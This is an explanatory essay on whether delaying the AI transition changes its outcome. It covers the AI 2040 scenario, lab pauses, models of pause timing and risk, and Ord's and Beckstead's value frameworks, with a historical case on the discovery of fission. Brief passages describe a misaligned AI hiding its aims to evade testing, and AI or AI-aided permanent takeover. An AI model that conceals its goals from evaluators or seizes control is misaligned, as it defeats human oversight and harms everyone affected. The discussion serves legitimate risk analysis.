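# Path Dependence and Whether a Delayed AI Transition Reaches the Same Destination

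## What could differ if the AI transition came later

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most of the work, including research, that people now do, and societies reorganise themselves around it. Companies or governments may postpone the transition, and people disagree about what that would do. It might change only the date, or it might also change who builds the most capable systems, who profits from them and what rules apply to them.

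*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the non-profit research group AI Futures Project, describes the American and Chinese governments acting together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The group recommends this delay but does not predict it. If the delay succeeded, the AI systems of 2040 might be the same ones that 2030 would have had, with the same owners and under the same laws. Alternatively, the systems might have different makers and owners, and the public might have had ten years' practice in living with weaker ones.

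The question has become a practical one in late 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support the tools needed to slow development deliberately. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and that on 30 November Anthropic postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks while OpenAI's leaders called for limits on superintelligence. Neither company wants to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls a halt or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks only for a slower pace.

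### Kinds of delay

Delays differ in who slows down, what stops, and how long the delay lasts, and each of these affects where the world ends up.

A single laboratory can delay only itself, and not for long if it wants to keep its lead. Amodei, quoted in The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, described six weeks as a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) formalizes the same limit by modeling a laboratory that has promised to keep its monthly risk below a ceiling. A useful pause has to begin before the laboratory breaks the ceiling, last long enough to make the resumed work safe, and end before the laboratory's lead runs out. Among the pauses the model covers, the best length is either zero or the whole lead. Starting the pause early does not help, because early safety research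 yields little and its lessons fade before the final models arrive.

People disagree about whether one country can usefully slow down alone. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes the usual worry that a state that slows its own development risks falling behind its rivals, so almost any lasting restraint needs international verification. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, is less worried. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, he argues that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. Both may be partly right. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), knowledge leaking from the leader closes about a tenth of the follower's gap each month, and the follower also does its own research. If the leader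 stops, the follower overtakes it after about 12 months.

In the same model, a delay by all the leading powers lowers the risk more than a delay by one. The probability of a global catastrophe is 80 percent when both sides race and 29 percent when the leader pauses alone, at the best moment, and spends the pause on safety. When both sides pause and keep their word, it is 6.7 percent for a 24-month pause and 2.3 percent for a 36-month pause. These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Their order is more reliable than their exact values, because it stays the same when the model is refitted so that a full-speed takeoff (the burst of rapid progress at the end) lasts 36 months instead of 18. The four figures are then 87, 49, 26 and 10 percent.

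Which stage of AI development stops matters as much as who stops. Anthropic has postponed pre-training, the long and costly stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, but smaller research continues and will make up some of the lost time, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) noted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) finds that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to AGI, AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, and then pause briefly before fully releasing it to the public. A proposed treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives a reason to stop sooner: once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments must police the running of models as well as the training of new ones, which takes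 more invasive controls.

These choices leave society in different conditions when the delay ends. If only training stops, existing systems can keep spreading. According to a Semafor column on the AI 2040 scenario, today's systems could feed years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped now. Kokotajlo thinks AI frozen at its present level would still transform the world over 20 years, on the scale of the internet. After ten years of such a halt, people would have long experience with weaker AI before they encountered superintelligence. They would have much less if the pause came between training and release, while the finished system stayed inside one company.

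Finally, the length of the delay determines what else has time to change. In six weeks, a company can tighten its security. In a year or two, a rival can catch up and an election can replace a government. Over a decade, computing power accumulates. Kokotajlo estimates that if an agreement collapsed, the racers would have perhaps ten times, possibly a hundred times, as much of it as they would have had without the agreement. Some changes would take even longer. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter wanted to use the extra time to raise human intelligence before anyone builds superintelligence. One of the scenario's authors replied that doing this for the whole population would be almost impossible in less than about 30 years, which would make a delay to 2040 too short for that purpose.

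### Three layers of a destination

The destination is the lasting state that follows the transition. It has three layers:

- the technologies that exist, including how capable AI is and how it works;
- who holds power and wealth, among countries, companies and people;
- the institutions and values that govern, from constitutions and property law to what people believe a good life is.

A later AI transition could produce the same technologies as an earlier one but differ in other ways, such as who controls them. In the AI 2040 scenario, countries agree in the mid-2030s to pause once AI matches the best human experts. By then research is open, several companies in several countries have caught up, and AI is a commodity whose makers compete for customers. Only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs, and a citizens' dividend supports people who have lost theirs. If one company had instead reached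 the same level some years earlier, in secret, and kept its lead, Kokotajlo fears that a few chief executives, or one president, would control the only large groups of expert-level AIs and could use them to manipulate elections.

The same country could also lead the world under different institutions. Kokotajlo sees a real chance that superintelligence would end American democracy, because it would be as useful in domestic political struggles as against foreign enemies. The United States would then be the leading power, as it might have been had its democracy survived, but under a wholly different form of government. He also expects new ideologies to replace old ones, and points out that the Industrial Revolution changed people's religion and politics as well as their wealth. He adds that the speed of human thought limits this kind of social change, though AI assistants would speed it up.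 If that is right, a delay may matter most for institutions and beliefs. It would give people more years to revise their laws and beliefs before AI develops too fast for them to keep up, though the revisions might not be improvements.

The technologies could also differ. OpenAI's 30 November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, to be loosened as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. If governments adopted such limits and never loosened them, some machines would never be built. People often object to slowing down by saying that if one company or country holds back, another will build the same thing. That may be true of the technologies, but who owns them and which laws govern them could still differ.

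### Same, better or worse

On one view, a delay would change only the date of the AI transition. The causes that drive AI forward, such as cheaper computing, accumulated knowledge and the money to be made, would still be there when the delay ended and would lead to the same result. This is called a pure delay, in which every later event happens in the same way but later by the same amount. Economists often assume a pure delay in their models because it is simple, so its use there is not evidence that real delays behave this way.

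Another answer is that the later destination would be better. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and holds that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. If he is right, a delay could lower the risk rather than only postpone it, provided the time is used to prepare. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, says the main use for that time is work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend. Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough, partly because a capable system with the wrong aims might hide them until it no longer needed to, so researchers could not simply test for the fault and fix it.

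The third answer is that the later destination would be worse. Superintelligence could help people reduce other dangers, among which McAleese counts synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single molecules), so a delay would leave people exposed to them for longer. He adds that war, or a stock of unused computing power that allows a sudden jump in AI capability, could make AI itself more dangerous after a delay. Amodei worries about who would hold power, since authoritarian states might build AI first. To choose between the second and third answers, McAleese compares the existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) with all the other existential risks together. If the risk from AI is relatively high, delay tends to lower the total, and if it is relatively low, delay tends to raise it. This rule is sound for existential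 risk but covers nothing else, so it would not count against a delay that left humanity equally safe but with a worse government in charge.

All three answers may be true of the same delay, which could produce the same machines, controlled by worse actors but under better laws. The answers are also about probabilities. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that something like its plan happens at 5 to 20 percent, and he cites a risk of total catastrophe of roughly 15 percent even if it does. When he says that a slower path leads somewhere better, he means that it makes a good outcome more likely.

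### The cost of the interval and the worth of the destination

If a delayed AI transition reaches the same destination, the loss from delay is whatever people go without while they wait. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a slower transition would mean more such deaths. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers a way to count them, using a model in which all of science pauses for one year. The pause affects patients only from some later date, so people who die before then lose nothing, while people born after it live their whole lives as if medicine were held back by part of a year. For people alive on that date, the chance of reaching a given later age is their chance of surviving to that date, which the pause does not change, multiplied by the share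 of people their age who survive from then to the later age with the delayed medicine.

For people alive now, the length of the wait may be most of what matters. Bostrom compares superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", meaning ordinary ageing and death. A patient who will die anyway may reasonably accept a dangerous operation, so Bostrom concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. That conclusion rests on a person-affecting stance, which counts only what happens to people who already exist. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that this stance is correct. He left the question of how timing affects humanity's survival, apart from the interests of people now living, for later work that he might never do.

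Counting the people who come later shifts the balance. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents the value of humanity's existence at each moment as a curve over time. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and the area between the old curve and a new one is the value of changing it. Suppose that life is worth 1 unit a year before the transition and 10 units a year after it, and that human history ends in 1,000 years whatever anyone does. Delaying the transition by ten years loses 9 units a year, or 90 in total. If the later transition leads to a world worth 11 units a year, the remaining 990 years add 990 units, eleven times the loss. If it leads to a world worth 9 units a year, the delay loses 990 units on top of the 90. These figures are invented, but the proportions would be similar for any destination that lasts far longer than the delay. They do not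 hold if the difference fades. An advantage of 1 unit a year that vanished after 50 years would add 50 units, less than the 90 lost.

The ethics of slowing AI therefore depends heavily on whether a delay would change the destination. Somebody who expects the same destination should regard a long delay as a loss, perhaps one worth reducing by letting existing systems spread in the meantime. Somebody who expects a different and lasting destination should care much more about which one it is than about the decade. The calculation is also sensitive to the assumption that history ends at a fixed date. If the end also came ten years later, the delay would lose nothing, because the same 1,000 good years would follow ten extra years at the old level. *On the value of advancing progress* (Ord 2024) shows that the standard case for hastening progress depends on whether the end date is fixed, and that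 nobody knows enough about what will end human history to settle the question.

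## Speed-ups and trajectory changes

*Astronomical Waste* (2003) strongly influenced the philosophical debate about delay. In it, Bostrom argued that very advanced technology could let people settle the reachable universe and support an enormous population living happy lives there. Every year of delay in developing that technology therefore means that many good lives are never lived, a loss he thought extremely large on plausible assumptions. He still advised utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, to put safety ahead of speed in developing technology, because the probability that people ever settle space matters more than the date.

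According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, writers now often use the phrase for the loss from an expansion that fails or goes wrong, as it would if humanity died out, rather than from its delay. The two losses differ greatly in size, and much of the later theory is an attempt to work out by how much.

### Pace and direction

Beckstead's (2013) doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, drew the distinction between speed-ups and trajectory changes that later writers took up. He defines the world's development trajectory as a rough summary of how the future will unfold, including how rich and happy people are, which technologies they have, and how far their science and culture have developed. He suggests picturing it as a collection of graphs, each plotting one of these features over time.

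If a doctor cures a child's blindness, the child's better life is what Beckstead calls a proximate benefit, a fairly quick and predictable one. The child may also grow up to be more productive, so that the economy develops very slightly faster and some inventions arrive sooner. Beckstead calls this speeding up development, because the world moves along the same trajectory more quickly, whereas a trajectory change alters the trajectory itself.

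Beckstead tells these apart by asking whether the same thing would have happened anyway. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, so Edison's work sped up development. Beckstead thinks the same is probably true of computers, wheelbarrows and the printing press. By contrast, a particular group of men wrote the US Constitution, they could easily have written something else, and later generations have found it hard to amend. Trajectory changes range in size from human extinction to the loss of a well-loved species of dolphin.

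A delay to AI could slow development or change its trajectory. Putting off a new drug by two years would be a slowdown, but the trajectory might change if different people came to write the rules for superintelligence during the pause.

Beckstead argues that direction matters more than pace. He roughly estimates that civilization's expected future is ten billion years long. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years, while humanity could realistically speed up its technological and moral progress by decades at best. The comparison depends heavily on the ten-billion-year estimate. If the expected future were 10,000 years long, the same cut in risk would add less than four days.

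Bostrom's rule of thumb is to maximize the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Beckstead replies that a lasting change in values or social norms could make the whole future a hundredth or a millionth better or worse without any catastrophe, and that such small changes may be easier to bring about. He made the same point in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), where he concluded that Bostrom's reasoning supports protecting humanity's long-term potential, but not specifically by reducing existential risk. On this view, a delay that left the risk of extinction unchanged could still do great good or harm.

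Beckstead also warns that changing the speed of development can change its trajectory. Suppose the next century holds a 1 percent chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1 percent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 percent chance that a major nuclear war ends humanity. The risk of extinction from nuclear war is then one in a million. If faster development got humanity through the dangerous period in 99 years instead of 100, the risk would fall by a hundredth, or one in a hundred million. Over a future of ten billion years, that reduction would add 100 expected years, far more than the one year saved. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay would lose 100 expected years.

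Beckstead calls this calculation speculative and is open to somebody else producing one that shows a loss of 100 years from faster development, but he doubts that all such effects cancel out. His example also assumes that the danger is proportional to how long people are exposed to it. That is reasonable for a war that could break out in any year, but much less so for a danger created by new technology, which people would face whether they reached that technology early or late.

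### The value of a whole future

Ord can add things up because his single curve of value over time takes the place of Beckstead's collection of graphs. He writes v(t) for its height at time t, measured per year. Time runs from the present, t = 0, to the end of humanity's future, which he calls τ (the Greek letter tau). The total value, V, equals the average height of the curve, v̄, multiplied by its length:

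V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ

The meaning of the height depends on one's theory of value. For a classical utilitarian, it is total happiness minus total suffering at that moment. Others could also count knowledge, art or the natural environment, or subtract something for inequality.

Ord's curve requires value to be at least roughly quantitative, so that it can be added up, and to be assignable to particular times, so that the total is the sum of the value at each time. Many views about future populations meet these conditions, including the view that more happy people are always better. The view that a history should be judged by the average well-being of everyone who will ever live does not, because it makes the worth of a life depend on lives in other centuries. Ord also gives a year in the distant future the same weight as this one. His method covers only value, so it has no bearing on whether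 a government may break a promise or restrict a freedom to slow AI down.

Ord's curve loses some information by reducing history to one line. Beckstead and Bostrom have also pictured humanity's situation as a point moving through a space with many dimensions, such as technology, wisdom and the ability to cooperate. In that picture, a pure delay follows the same path and reaches each place later, whereas a trajectory change leaves the path. Ord's curve shows a change of destination only if the change makes the world better or worse, so two futures under different rulers look identical if they are equally good.

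### Four idealized changes

Ord studies four simple ways of altering the curve, two that move it in time and two that raise it.

An advancement shifts the whole future curve earlier by a small amount, δ years. A speed-up, in Ord's strict sense, permanently raises the rate of progress by a factor γ. With a speed-up of 1 percent, people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, so the lead over the old schedule keeps growing. A gain adds a fixed amount, g, to the value of every later moment. An enhancement multiplies the value of every later moment by a factor k, so it adds more to a rich or large future than to a poor one.

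| Change | Its opposite | New curve | Change in total value, end date fixed | Change in total value, end date moves too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Delay | v(t + δ) | about (v(τ) − v(0)) × δ | about −v(0) × δ |
| Speed-up | Slow-down | v(γt) | about (v(τ) − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | −v̄ × (1 − 1/γ) × τ |
| Gain | Loss | v(t) + g | g × τ | does not arise |
| Enhancement | Diminution | k × v(t) | (k − 1) × v̄ × τ | does not arise |

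Real events can combine all four changes, and the new curve is then k × v(γt + δ) + g. A delay is an advancement with a negative δ. A slow-down has a γ below 1, a loss has a negative g, and a diminution has a k below 1.

The value of a gain or an enhancement is proportional to τ, so it doubles if humanity lasts twice as long. The value of an advancement does not depend on τ, except that a longer history may reach greater heights. So Ord thinks it is very hard for a mere shift in dates to matter as much as a permanent improvement when the future is long.

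A temporary pause on AI is a delay, while a law that permanently slowed all later progress would be a slow-down, and their effects can differ greatly. Suppose a future lasts 10,000 years, quickly reaches a value of 10 a year and stays there. If progress slowed by 1 percent for good and the end of history moved back in proportion, the future would last about 101 years longer and gain about 1,010 units of value. If the end date did not move, the slow-down would reduce the total by only a few units, because people would spend almost all their time at a value of 10 either way.

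### What a pure delay costs

Ord derives the formula for an advancement by dividing the area under a curve into three pieces. He first extends the old curve δ years beyond τ, as history would have continued if humanity had survived a little longer. A is the thin slice under the next δ years, B is everything from there to τ, and C is the thin slice beyond τ.

Without the advancement, humanity gets A + B. With it, people jump to where they would have been δ years later, so they skip A and live through B earlier. If the end date has not changed, they have δ years left at the end, in which they get C, so their total is B + C. B is in both totals, so its rises and falls don't affect the difference, which is C − A. A and C are narrow slices, so each is nearly a rectangle. A is about v(0) × δ and C is about v(τ) × δ, which gives the figure in the table.

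If the end instead comes δ years earlier as well, nobody reaches C. The new total is B alone, so the only effect of the advancement is that people lose A.

A delay adds δ years at the present level, which Ord draws as a flat stretch, before people follow the old curve. If the end date is fixed, they gain v(0) × δ from the extra years but lose v(τ) × δ because they never reach the last δ years of that curve. If the end also comes δ years later, they live through the whole old curve and keep the extra years.

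If a year is worth 1 unit now and 10 at the end, as before, and humanity lasts another 10,000 years at an average of 10 units a year, the whole future is worth 100,000 units. If the end date is fixed, a one-year delay adds a year worth 1 and removes a year worth 10, for a net loss of 9. If the delay also postpones the end by a year, there is a net gain of 1.

A loss of 9 is 0.009 percent of 100,000, so a one-year delay would offset its own loss if it permanently raised the value of later years from 10 to 10.0009. If it permanently lowered their value by the same amount, the total loss would double. The delay loses 9 units however long the future lasts, so the improvement required to offset that loss shrinks as the future gets longer. It would have to be 0.9 percent over 100 years but only 0.00009 percent over a million.

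Some delays are temporary because the world catches up with its old schedule. Ord's formula for temporary advancements can be reversed to cover this case. The loss from a delay of δ years is about (v(e) − v(0)) × δ, where v is the value of life per year, 0 is the start of the delay, and e is the date at which the old schedule resumes. If that value had risen from 1 unit to 4 by the time progress caught up, a one-year delay would lose only 3 units. The date at which history ends doesn't affect this loss, since everything after the catch-up happens as it would have without the delay.

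### Whether the end date moves

Ord divides the possible endings of human history by whether their timing depends on human progress. Progress does not affect when the sun burns out, an asteroid strikes or a supervolcano erupts. The timing of other endings, such as nuclear war, resource exhaustion and slow decay under accumulated bureaucracy, depends on how far civilization has developed. The clearest case is a technology so destructive that humanity dies out soon after discovering it, because faster progress would bring both the discovery and the extinction forward. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that gets better as it goes on, which lets the listener reach the best songs sooner but leaves one fewer song to hear.

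If AI is the technology that ends history, a pure delay gives people only one more year of life as it is now, worth 1 unit in the example. Somebody who believes that disaster is certain whenever superintelligence arrives should therefore welcome a delay, but only for the extra years. Ord extends the argument beyond extinction. If the bad ending is a worldwide dictatorship that leaves people permanently worse off than today, the question is whether progress makes it begin sooner.

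Estimating the value of a delay doesn't require knowing whether the end date is fixed. Let p be the probability that it is. In the example, a one-year advancement gains 9 units with probability p and loses 1 unit otherwise, so its expected value is 9p − (1 − p), or 10p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above 10 percent. Ord mentions this result in passing as a promising way to rescue the case for progress. In general the threshold is v(0) divided by v(τ), so if the final years were worth 100 times the present, the threshold would be 1 percent.

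For a delay, the signs reverse. If there is an even chance that the end date is fixed, a one-year pure delay has an expected loss of 4 units, or 0.004 percent of the future. On these figures, a pure delay is a small expected loss for anyone who puts the chance of a fixed end above 10 percent, as most people probably would. They should be less confident about v(τ), which is the value of humanity's last years rather than its best ones. A civilization that declined for its last few centuries might end no better off than people are today, and then even a fixed end date would give no reason to hurry.

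Ord thinks economists have tended to miss the problem because their models often let progress continue forever. Such models have no end point for a speed-up to bring forward, so they never show the lost year. Discounting also hides the loss, because it gives little weight to the distant years in which it would occur.

Between the two kinds of ending is the possibility that humanity faces some chance of extinction every year, so that an extra year of waiting adds a year of exposure. Bostrom calls this state risk, as opposed to transition risk, which comes from passing through a change, however quickly. Suppose that the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 during a one-year delay and that later dangers are only postponed. The year adds 1 unit but puts 100,000 units at a risk of 1 in 10,000, an expected loss of 10. The net loss is 9, the same as with a fixed end date.

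Natural dangers alone would not produce that result. Ord cites the fossil record as evidence that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 1,000 per century, or under 1 in 100,000 per year. In the example, that risk takes away less than 1 unit, and the extra year is worth slightly more than that. Waiting does harm in this way only if other human-made dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered disease, are much larger than the natural ones and would persist during the delay.

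### Small shifts and real delays

Ord restricts the framework to small changes and leaves large ones for later work. He expects realistic advancements to be a matter of days, and thinks that advancing civilization by a whole year might take about a year's effort by everyone alive. Using the same figures as before, a six-week delay loses about 1 unit if it delays all of civilization and not only one company's training run. A delay from 2030 to 2040 is too large for the framework to cover.

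The arithmetic still works for a ten-year delay, which loses ten times as much value as a one-year delay if value has levelled off long before a fixed end date. But it also assumes that value stays flat during the delay, which is unlikely over a decade in which existing AI systems spread and other research continues. If the waiting years were worth 2 units each on average, the delay would lose 80 units instead of 90. If a war broke out during those years, the loss could be far larger. Ord's method also requires everything else to stay roughly the same, which is hard to believe over ten years.

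The rectangles are accurate when value changes slowly (Ord's illustration is less than 5 percent a year), but they can mislead when a transition is very close. Suppose v jumps from 1 to 10 six months from now. A one-year advancement skips six months at 1 and six months at 10, so piece A is worth 5.5 units and the advancement gains 4.5. A one-year delay still loses 9. The advancement gains less than the delay loses because it can bring the jump forward by only six months, whereas the delay postpones it by a full year.

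The most serious mismatch is that when Ord imagines advancing progress by a year, he moves everything forward together, including science, the economy, population, culture and moral norms. He remarks that domains that lag behind would otherwise hold back the rest. Governments that delay AI hold back one domain while elections, births and other sciences carry on. Strictly, then, delaying AI alone cannot produce a pure delay. How much this matters depends on whether these other changes affect how AI turns out, which is the subject of differential progress.

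A change of pace is also a change of trajectory in the ordinary sense of the word. The EA Forum defines a trajectory change as a lasting change to total value at every point in the long-term future. An advancement along a curve that keeps rising fits that definition, since it leaves people better off at every later date than they would otherwise have been. Beckstead's contrast holds only if "trajectory" means the course history takes, regardless of when it passes each point. In Ord's terms, advancements and speed-ups move the curve sideways, while gains and enhancements move it up. Ord separates "changing where we are going" from changing how soon people get there in his paper on progress.

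Ord accepts that even a plain sideways shift, if it were as large as a year, would probably alter countless later events in unpredictable ways. He sets these changes aside because only a systematic effect, one that makes the future better or worse on average, can change the expected value. Beckstead's nuclear example describes a systematic effect. Another would follow from the claim, which Ord reports, that steady economic growth of 3 to 5 percent a year keeps societies stable. If that is true, slowing an economy that grows at 2 percent could be dangerous, while slowing one that grows at 5 percent might do no harm. A delay to AI could have a systematic effect in either direction.

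### What would have happened anyway

To decide whether an improvement is a true gain, Ord asks whether it would have come later anyway. If so, its benefit lasts only until the date it would otherwise have arrived. Most scientific discoveries fail this test, as Edison's light bulb does, because they would have come later anyway. The test guards against classifying every improvement as a gain or enhancement, which is tempting because these look far more valuable than advancements.

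The test greatly changes the estimated benefit of a delay. Suppose a one-year delay, which loses 9 units in the example, gives a parliament time to pass a good law on AI that makes every later year 1 percent better. Later years are worth 10 units each, so the law adds 0.1 units a year, or 1,000 units over 10,000 years, which is more than a hundred times the loss. But if parliament would have passed the same law 50 years later without the delay, the benefit is only 5 units, which is less than the loss. The delay would break even only if it brought the law forward by 90 years.

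We also need to check whether the harms of a delay are permanent. A delay that lets a dangerous company take the lead harms the long-term future only if the damage is never undone. A delayed cure harms the people who needed it in the meantime, but later generations lose nothing once doctors have it.

Speed-ups can also turn out to be advancements. If people were bound to find a better way of organizing research eventually, finding it now only brings the date forward. Ord thinks the agricultural revolution was probably bound to happen, because people took up farming independently in at least five parts of the world. Scholars disagree more about whether the industrial revolution would have happened at all if it had not begun as it did, and the phonetic alphabet seems to have arisen only once. Similarly, if others are sure to make an invention later, holding it back only delays it. The slow-down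 is permanent only if nobody ever makes the invention.

Ord considers this a serious challenge to many supposed enhancements. Those most likely to meet it involve saving something irreplaceable, or improving the values that guide society just before they become permanently fixed. Reducing existential risk meets it easily, since a catastrophe counts as existential only if recovery is impossible or nearly so. In his formulas, raising humanity's chance of surviving the near future has the same effect as an enhancement, because it multiplies the expected value of everything afterwards. In the example, if the chance of survival is 80 percent, raising it to 80.0072 percent is worth as much as avoiding a one-year delay with a fixed end date.

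### Choosing between lasting states

A skeptic may doubt that anything done now has effects that last 10,000 years. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, call this the washing-out hypothesis: the expected differences between available actions shrink so fast with time that near-term effects matter most. They accept that this is true of some decisions, but describe conditions under which it fails.

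Greaves and MacAskill consider all the situations the world could be in at a given moment. Some groups of these situations are what they call persistent states, and others call attractor states, meaning that once the world enters one, it can be expected to stay there for an extremely long time. Human extinction is the plainest example. They also have in mind futures in which an AI with the wrong aims, or a dictator helped by an AI, takes permanent control. Suppose that several such states exist, that some are much better than others, and that the world is not yet in any of them but may soon settle into one. Then an action that changes the odds between them will have effects that last as long as the states themselves.

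Speeding up or slowing down progress does not by itself determine which such state comes about. If every path leads to the same one, an earlier start adds at most some extra years in it. Suppose instead that two states are possible, one worth 10 units a year and the other 8, and that whichever comes about lasts 10,000 years. The better state is then worth 20,000 units more in total. A one-year delay with a fixed end date loses about 9 units, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the probability of the better state by more than about 0.045 percentage points, or 1 in 2,200. If it lowered that probability by the same amount, the total loss would be about 18 units.

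Greaves and MacAskill roughly estimate how large a shift money might buy. They assume at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and suppose $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. This lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, which is worth 1 unit in the 10,000-year example, about as much as a six-week delay loses. They regard the figures as highly conservative, and they admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Their 1 percent is a guess about the effect of money, and a government deciding on a delay would need a similar estimate for the effect of time. It would also have to be confident that the extra months made the better state more likely rather than less.

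## When a postponed event turns out differently

The argument that a delay to AI would change the destination has four steps:

1. A delay is a pure delay only if it postpones everything that affects the outcome by the same amount.
2. Slowing AI leaves other processes running, such as elections, rivals' chip industries, safety research, law, public opinion and ageing.
3. AI therefore arrives in different conditions from those it would have met earlier.
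4. If the outcome is sensitive to those conditions, the destination changes.

Changing the speed of every process in history by the same factor would, almost by definition, change when events happen but not the trajectory. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make this point about acceleration in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. But technology can speed up without people doing so. They imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. For the people involved, this would be like living through the original century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

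Delaying AI while people carry on as usual gives them more time to think and act before it arrives. But unless the delay also slows the burst of progress that follows, people will have to make decisions as hurriedly in 2040 as they would have in 2030. The extra years help only with what people can prepare in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this includes agreements to share power and the reform of slow institutions.

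Some of the processes that continue during a delay run on schedules that AI companies can't change. Americans will elect a president in November 2028 who will take office in January 2029, so delaying a system's release by two months, from December 2028 to February 2029, would put it under a new administration. Ageing is slower but just as regular. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day, or about 124 million over two years, so a long delay gradually replaces the voters and officials who will have to deal with AI.

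Other processes continue during a delay. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, describes the Dutch company ASML's near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips. He thinks copying them might take well over a decade. A two-year delay would probably end with the monopoly intact, but a 20-year delay might not.

Law, public opinion and safety research depend more on AI itself, because they develop partly in response to what AI can do. Even so, official procedures take a minimum amount of time. In 2020 American regulators met to consider Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules required them to give at least 15 days' notice of the meeting.

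The delay itself can also change the conditions under which AI is developed. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work from civilian companies into the military, where it would be less open and more focused on destructive uses.

### Order and date

Even a week's delay would slightly change the conditions under which AI arrives, so the argument depends on whether the outcome is sensitive to those conditions. Let T be the date AI arrives, C(T) the conditions on that date, and F the rule that turns conditions into a destination. A delay of δ years changes the destination only if F(C(T + δ)) differs from F(C(T)), however much happens in between.

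Path dependence does not show that a delay would change the outcome, because a process can depend heavily on the order of events without depending on when the sequence begins. In a card game, the order of the cards may decide who wins. But if the players put the shuffled pack away and play the next day, the same person wins, provided they play as they would have the day before.

An outcome can also depend on when an event happens and not on the path that led to it. For example, whether a ship clears a sandbar may depend on the tide when it arrives, regardless of its route.

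A postponed AI transition can turn out differently because delaying AI alone changes the order of events. If the whole world stopped and restarted together, the order would stay the same. But when only AI is delayed, an election that would have come after superintelligence now comes before it, and so does a law that parliament was still debating. Path dependence can then make a passing difference, such as who happened to be in office, permanent.

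### Fission, 1934 to 1938

Nuclear fission splits a heavy atomic nucleus into smaller ones, releasing a great deal of energy and free neutrons that can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Physicists produced fission for more than four years before they recognised it, so the case gives some idea of how much the date of a discovery can matter.

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium, the heaviest element then known, with neutrons, hoping to make element 93. They got a confusing mixture of radioactive products. According to *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015), Fermi compared one product with the elements from 86 to 92, found no match, and concluded it must be heavier than uranium. He did not consider far lighter elements because physicists believed a neutron could knock nothing larger than an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) out of its target.

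Several people came close to discovering nuclear fission before 1938. In 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack wrote that the nucleus might conceivably break up "into several large fragments" (translation published by Physics Today). Fermi knew of her suggestion but did not pursue it. Noddack had damaged her reputation by wrongly claiming to have discovered element 43, and most physicists did not know the journal in which she published. Fermi's group in Rome also covered a uranium sample with aluminium foil to block its natural alpha particles, and the foil blocked the fission fragments too. In 1936 the Berlin chemist Fritz Strassmann found signs of barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium, but his colleague Lise Meitner told him to throw the results away. He and Otto Hahn finally proved that barium was there in December 1938. Within weeks Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden,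 and her nephew Otto Frisch had explained that the uranium nucleus had split.

It is less certain that anyone would have understood the evidence earlier. Emilio Segrè, a member of Fermi's group, thought that fission would have been easy to discover in 1935 if any of them had grasped the importance of Noddack's article. But in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* he admits that, even without the foil, the group might not have understood the large electrical pulses from the fragments. He had heard that a Swiss team saw such pulses and blamed them on its detector. Pearson points out that Frisch's confirming experiment would have been no harder in 1935 than in 1939. However, Meitner and Frisch built their explanation on a picture of the nucleus that Niels Bohr proposed only in 1936. Physicists could therefore more plausibly have recognized fission in 1936 or 1937 than in 1934.

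Conditions changed in the meantime. In 1935 Fermi was working in Mussolini's Italy and Meitner in Hitler's Germany. By early 1939 Fermi had emigrated to the United States and Meitner had fled Germany, and refugees from the Nazis later played a vital part in the American bomb project. War broke out nine months after the discovery of fission.

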